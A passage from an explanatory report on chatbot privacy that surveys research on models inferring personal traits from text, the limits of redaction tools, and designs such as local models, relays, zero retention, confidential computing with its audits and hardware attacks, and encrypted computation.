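Two students found the repeated warnings tedious within one session. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues call for longer studies, which could show whether people still read the panel after a month.

### What ordinary text gives away

Redaction tools look for words that state something about a person, but a language model can also infer facts that no single word states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration, in which models read the comments of real Reddit users and guessed traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" points to Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same profiles, so the test covered only traits that a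 careful person could also find, though the models found them far faster and more cheaply.

Chat histories reveal similar information. After Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves, their model still inferred the user's country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. For country and gender, the first 5% of a history was nearly enough. Country may have been unusually easy to infer because language alone would identify many of the Brazilians. Chats can also reveal health information, as they did in the mental health conversations that Wang and colleagues simulated.

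The experiment with 315 messages seems to suggest the opposite. Zhou and colleagues had two other models guess the details behind the placeholders, and the guesses were right only about 5 to 8% of the time. But those models had to recover an exact name or place from a single message. Guessing that someone is a woman in her thirties is much easier, particularly with months of her chats to read. Redaction therefore hides identifiers much better than it hides general facts about a person, such as age and gender.

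A separate study, *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people can foresee and prevent such guesses. It surveyed 240 US adults using 32 short, artificial online comments, each of which gave away one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants saw four comments each and rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They identified the trait a comment gave away 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%).

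The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They also gave ChatGPT the same task and ran the comments through Rescriber.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, with vaguer wording | 12% |

Rescriber's figures exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to change. Counting those as failures lowers its rates to about 19% and 9%. Its designers built it to catch stated details, so this tests its limits rather than its ordinary work. ChatGPT did best, but using it this way means giving OpenAI the original text.

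Most participants reworded the comment and left the clue in place. One comment said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still guessed the job. Another participant replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which blocked the inference. In a sample of 124 rewrites, rewording blocked the inference 37% of the time, deletion 63% and generalisation 67%. Wang and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in that sample, so all three rates are too high for ordinary rewrites, but the ranking is probably right.

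People would probably do worse in real chats, where nobody tells them which trait to hide, though they might try harder with their own secrets than with a stranger's comment. Some wouldn't try at all, since 28% of participants weren't concerned about any of the four inferences they saw.

### Who should do the work?

All these tools rely on users to fix a problem that operators create by how they use conversations. A person with a worrying test result has to check the highlighted words, choose between three ways of disguising them and remember that the tool may have missed some. People who are ill, hurried or unsure of the language will manage this least well, and they may have the most sensitive information to protect. After a leak, an operator could also blame the user for not using the tool.

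Hadi Nezhad and colleagues argue that users must keep control because decisions depend on things a chatbot may not or shouldn't know, such as who owns the information and what the user is trying to do. The disagreement in *RedactionBench* over context-dependent details supports this argument. So does a finding from Zhou and colleagues, who asked at least five people which of two redacted messages was more private and often got no clear majority.

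But users know only part of what the decision requires. Anna knows how she would feel if her employer saw the letter, but not which details the model needs to write it, and people who are unsure tend to share. One participant in the Rescriber study removed some health information, expecting a worse answer, and was surprised to get a very similar one. The experiments with GPT-5 suggest that her experience was typical.

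It would make sense to divide the work between software, chatbot operators and users. Hardly any task needs a password or a social security number, so software on the user's device could hide these without asking. Operators could also do more. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest that when a user says she is about to paste in some emails for sorting, the chatbot could ask for only the text, without the senders' details. Users would then have to make only the few decisions that depend on their own circumstances, and they might give those proper attention.

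A redaction tool can't protect Anna from inferences drawn from a long chat history, however she divides the work with it. She can't remove the clues from hundreds of chats about recipes, children and spreadsheets without making the chatbot useless to her. Protection has to come from limits on which chats the operator keeps and how it uses them, or from a system that prevents the operator from reading them.

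## Can a chatbot answer without its operator being able to read the conversation?

An operator can't read a conversation with a model that runs on the user's own device. Confidential computing is meant to achieve the same result on the operator's servers by processing the text inside protected hardware. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, this technology reached the mass market on 13 May 2026, when Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp.

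Some other designs hide who is asking, while others rely on a promise to store nothing. Cryptographers are working on ways to compute directly on encrypted text. The table shows what each design leaves exposed on the operator's side.

| Design | Operator | Hacker who breaks into the operator | Court that demands records from the operator | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's device | Never receives the text | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Gets nothing, unless the app reports back |
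| Relay that hides the user | Reads the text without an account attached | Gets text without an account | Gets text without an account | Could target the topic of the current chat |
| Promise not to store | Can read the text while answering | Could read new chats during the break-in | Gets little, unless it orders the operator to start keeping chats | Gets nothing if the operator keeps its promise |
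| Confidential computing | Would have to defeat the hardware or the software checks | Faces the same obstacles | Gets no readable text from the protected server | Could use only what leaves the server, such as search queries |
| Computation on encrypted text | Handles only unreadable text | Gets unreadable text | Gets unreadable text | Gets nothing |

These designs all leave the text readable on the user's screen, so they do not protect it from a malicious browser extension or a thief with the user's unlocked phone.

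### A model on the user's own device

Anyone can download an openly available model and run it without an internet connection, so Anna Cole's letter about her liver test never has to leave her laptop. Zufferey and colleagues write that a decent local chatbot with eight billion parameters needs a two-core processor, 2 GB of memory and 5 GB of storage. The memory figure looks too low, because eight billion parameters fill 4 GB even at half a byte each. A more realistic minimum is 8 GB.

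The larger drawback of local models is their lower quality. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, priced under $2,500, could run open models as good as the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. Most people don't own a card that powerful, and the models that fit on a phone are much smaller. A model that trails by a year may be good enough to explain a blood test, but the gap matters more for a complicated legal dispute.

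The user also becomes responsible for the conversation log, which is now a file on her laptop that the police can seize or a thief can copy.

### Hiding the user's identity

A relay forwards messages to the operator from its own internet address. One such relay, DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, offers what the company calls anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If Anna sent her letter this way, OpenAI would receive it without an account attached, but the letter contains her name and her doctor's, so she would have to remove both first.

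The operator of a simple relay can also read what it forwards, so users have to trust a second company. Apple and Meta avoid this in their private services with a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Another company runs the relay and sees the user's internet address but not the content of the request. The company that receives the request sees the relay's address instead of the user's. The two companies would have to work together to connect the user with the request.

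Someone who can watch traffic on both sides of a relay may be able to tell who sent a request from its timing alone. If a request leaves the relay a few milliseconds after Anna's phone sent one, it is probably hers. The security firm NCC Group found a timing weakness in the relay for Private AI Compute, Google's protected system for AI requests from phones. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a summary of NCC Group's review, rated the weakness hard to exploit. Google replied that the system has so many users that matching requests to people is difficult. That defence would be weaker for a service with few users, or in the middle of the night, when fewer people send requests.

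### Promising not to store anything

Under a zero-retention agreement, the operator promises to discard each message and reply once it has answered. Operators mostly offer these agreements to businesses and developers. Customers who had such an agreement with OpenAI were exempt from the 2025 court order that required the company to keep deleted chats.

But the operator can still read the text while answering, and the customer can't check that the operator deletes anything. The operator can also narrow its promise to delete later, as Anthropic has done for certain models.

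### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network. Confidential computing also protects data while a computer is using it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever that area writes to memory. The machine's administrators and its other software should see only scrambled data.

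Suppose Anna pastes her results into Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical description that the company last updated in October 2026, sets out roughly these steps:

1. When the server starts, its AMD processor calculates a measurement, a long number derived from the software it is loading. Changing one character of the software would produce a different number. Each layer of software then checks the next, up to the programs that run the model.
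2. Anna's phone contacts the server through an outside relay. It proves that it is running the real WhatsApp app without revealing whose phone it is, and sends a random number.
3. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys inside the protected area. The processor signs a report that ties together the measurement, the new public key and the phone's random number. This signed report is called an attestation.
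4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD and that the random number is its own. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recorded this version of the software in a log.
5. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts Anna's message with a key that only the phone and the protected area hold.
6. The model answers, and the server encrypts the reply and keeps nothing. When Anna asks a follow-up question, her phone sends the whole conversation again.

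Ordinary serving software can leave a dozen readable copies of a prompt in memory, so erasing it takes some care. Apple regularly recycles the memory that handles requests in Private Cloud Compute, its system for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers also generate new random encryption keys for their disks at every restart, so anything accidentally written to disk before the restart becomes unreadable.

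Apple and Meta also try to stop attackers from singling out one person. The software that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them. An attacker who took over one server could read the requests that arrived there, but couldn't direct Anna's requests to it.

### What users still have to trust

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is harmless, so somebody has to inspect it. Apple promised to publish the software for every production server, and iPhones send data only to servers running published software. Meta lets "eligible researchers" examine its programs but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. Outsiders also need to confirm that the programs match the source code, which was still difficult for WhatsApp's system, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*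 (2026).

Users also have to trust the chip maker, whose signature makes the attestation believable. Meta considers its system unable to defend against an attack in which its hardware suppliers take part. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system built at Stanford and sums up the same assumption as "In Jensen and Lisa We Trust", referring to the heads of Nvidia and AMD. The demonstration also required trust in Microsoft because it ran on rented Azure machines with closed-source software.

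Google's system requires users to place nearly all their trust in Google. The user's phone encrypts data to a key it already has, without checking the server's attestation itself. Google's key store lets the server use the matching private key only after another Google system has checked the attestation. Google also designs the chips that run the model. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware can include a way to extract the data.

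Dividing the work between companies can't remove the operator's power to read conversations, but it makes abuse harder. In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's servers with Intel and Nvidia chips, while keeping control of the software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a rule that at least two independent suppliers must vouch for the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

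The app on the user's phone shows the conversation in readable form and runs the checks. An update to WhatsApp could skip those checks or copy the text without anyone touching the protected server. A government that couldn't get chats from the server might therefore demand a change to the app. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing an update sent to billions of phones, but much less chance of noticing one sent to a single suspect.

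Finally, the design assumes that no side channel reveals the text. A side channel is indirect evidence, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Meta notes that AMD's technology isn't designed to defend against some side channels, and that the Nvidia chips in the system don't encrypt their own memory. Protected hardware also doesn't by itself hide the size and timing of data packets, which can reveal the topic of a chat to someone watching the network.

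### What the auditors found

Two security firms examined WhatsApp's system for Meta and listed 49 weaknesses between them, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits rated eight of its 28 as high severity. Four of the weaknesses it describes show how the checks can fail:

- The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to start a program that copied every message.
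- The measurement left out a description of the machine's hardware. An attacker could have added an imaginary device with permission to read protected memory.
- The phone believed the server's own statement about which security updates it had installed, so an attacker could have used old firmware with known faults.
- The attestation did not include a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation on a fake server indefinitely.

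In all four cases, Anna's phone would have accepted the server as genuine. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 weaknesses completely and four partly, and it chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits saw the weaknesses as mistakes in building the system rather than flaws in the basic idea, but it expects other companies to make similar mistakes. The audit is a good reason to trust WhatsApp's system more than an unaudited one that makes the same claims.

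Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days auditing Google's system but did not examine the AMD-based platform it runs on or the phone apps that use it. Apple (2026) has published a report on its controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute servers, including an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Such an examination tests whether a company follows its own procedures, not whether experts can break into its systems.

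### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Someone with physical access to a server could use equipment that cost less than $1,000 to record the traffic between its processor and memory. The researchers recovered secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including, in some cases, keys that sign attestations. With a signing key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

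An attacker would have to enter a data centre, which rules out most hackers but not the operator's own staff, whom the design is supposed to keep out. After the audit, Meta began publishing a list of the machines it authorises, and phones check against it. A key from an AMD processor in a machine that isn't on the list should therefore be useless against WhatsApp users.

More attacks will probably follow. According to Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog that supports confidential computing, the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year, and the infrastructure for checking attestations doesn't work at scale. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, contrast this hardware with end-to-end encryption, whose guarantees are mathematical. A single engineering mistake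 may be enough to make a chip breakable, while well-designed encryption would stay secure unless someone made a mathematical discovery.

A recent case shows that a provider's claim to use "protected hardware" doesn't guarantee privacy. In late 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers. Someone used them, which pointed to a breach or misuse. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware.

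This doesn't prove that anyone broke the hardware, because a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected area, for instance if a reseller decrypts it on the way. The hardware also gives little protection to a customer whose software never checks the attestation. Three providers are too few to show whether protected services leak more or less often than others.

### Who offers it

The ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini apps do not offer this protection. Google uses its system for features on Pixel phones, such as summarising recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Miller reports that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research into similar methods, and the first reason it gives is protecting the company's models from theft. An operator can adopt the hardware for that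 purpose and still keep readable conversation logs elsewhere.

Smaller companies have moved faster. The browser maker Brave introduced a protected version of its AI assistant in October 2026, though Antipov (2026) cautions in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф* that it doesn't yet fully guarantee privacy. Confer, a chatbot by Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal, has run on protected hardware since its launch.

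### Speed and price

Confidential computing slows a chatbot only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found that Nvidia's H100 chips produced 4 to 8% less text in the same time with the protection turned on. Even with an 8% loss, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take less than eleven. The loss shrank when the chip handled longer inputs or more requests at once.

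Storing nothing also means more processing. An ordinary chatbot can keep its calculations on the earlier part of a conversation and reuse them for the next reply, but Meta turns this off between requests. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a server that reuses its calculations processes about 5,000 tokens over ten exchanges. A server that starts again each time processes 500, then 1,000, and so on up to 5,000, for a total of 27,500. Reading old text costs much less than writing new text, so the operator's bill doesn't rise by the same factor.

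Prices are harder to compare. Confer's paid plan launched at $35 a month, when ChatGPT's standard plan cost $20, but a small company has fewer customers to cover its costs. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat is free.

### Computing on encrypted text

A person or computer can calculate with numbers without knowing what they are. Suppose Anna wants a stranger to add two liver values, 112 and 98. She adds secret numbers to them, 5,000 to the first and 3,000 to the second, and sends 5,112 and 3,098. The stranger returns the sum, 8,210. Anna subtracts 8,000 and gets 210, and the stranger has learned neither value.

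Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to multiplication and so to any calculation, including a language model's. The operator would receive scrambled text, compute a scrambled reply and never hold the key. Users would no longer have to trust the chip maker or the server's software to keep the text secret.

The obstacle is speed. *Cachemir*, a 2026 system for running language models this way, takes up to 100 seconds on a graphics chip to produce one token with an eight-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 300-token reply would take more than eight hours, and leading models are far larger.

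Another method splits the calculation between several companies, so that they would all have to collude to read the text. Anderson and colleagues think neither method will be practical for AI in the foreseeable future. They estimate that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle today, such as producing a digital signature.

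### What operators can no longer do

An operator that can't read chats can't look for abuse in them either, as Cross-Border Data Forum points out. Automated checks can still run inside the protected area and make the model refuse a dangerous request. But Meta designed its system so that the company can't learn the result of a check, even from the amount of data passing between its servers. If OpenAI had used such a design, it could not have banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for what she wrote.

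Operators may find it convenient to be unable to read conversations, because a company may not have to answer for what it couldn't see. The forum calls this "no knowledge, no liability". Researchers and courts would lose evidence. If a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions in a conversation that nobody stored, his family might never find out.

Engineers lose most of their usual tools for finding faults. Apple left out remote access and general-purpose logging. Meta's engineers can export numerical counters and log entries of types they have approved in advance. Its crash reports leave out parts that might contain a user's text. A fault that appears only with certain messages will be much harder to reproduce. The operator also can't use the chats to train its next model.

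Chat history is a problem too, because a server that keeps nothing can't show Anna last month's chat on a new laptop. Confer solves this by encrypting her history and keeping the key on her devices, so the operator stores the log but can't read it. If she loses every copy of the key, she loses her history.

### What web search and other tools leak

The protection doesn't cover requests the chatbot sends to outside services. When the model in WhatsApp's system needs recent facts, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. The user can see the queries or turn search off.

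These limits help, but a 100-character query can still contain "repeat liver test Elm Road Surgery Anna Cole". The model is supposed to leave out such details, but a user sees the query only after it has been sent. Anna would be wise to turn search off for that letter. The same applies to a local model connected to the web.

An agent has to reveal much more to the businesses it deals with, since a shop sees a purchase even if the agent's operator can't. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg promised a mode for personal agents in which even Meta could not see a user's information. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* a month later that this mode was coming soon to Muse. At the time, Meta could train on users' interactions with Muse unless they turned this off. Meta expects to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee on purchases, which gives it less reason to read users' messages for advertising.

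### Do people believe the guarantee?

In F-Secure's April 2026 survey, 51.4% of non-users said they would still avoid chatbots that came with a strong security guarantee. Those who distrusted chatbots, the people such a guarantee is meant to reassure, were more likely to say this. The share was 70% among the 73 non-users who cited distrust but not lack of need, compared with 51% among the 72 who cited lack of need but not distrust. The groups are small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 34 percentage points.

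F-Secure asked about a security layer that would catch harmful content, not a server that hides chats from its operator, so the result is only indirect evidence about confidential computing. Non-users' preferences for such a product are more relevant: 45% chose preventing the storage or sharing of their data, while only 21.8% chose an explanation of what happens to it.

Confidential computing is supposed to make trust in the operator unnecessary, but hardly anyone can check an attestation themselves. WhatsApp users can export a report of what their phone sent and which software received it, but the feature is off by default, and much of the report consists of signatures and long codes that only a specialist could interpret. Everyone else has to trust the company's app and researchers they don't know. That trust is hard to win when 39% of the American adults in DuckDuckGo's survey had no trust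 at all in large AI companies to protect their data. Fried thinks Meta can earn it only by building a new track record.

The features have similar names, so users can't easily tell which ones keep the operator from reading their conversations. OpenAI and Google can read "temporary chats" in ChatGPT and Gemini and store them for a while, whereas Meta built WhatsApp's "Incognito Chat" so that it can't read the conversation. A plain label on every chat window stating whether the operator can read the text would help users more than a description of the hardware.
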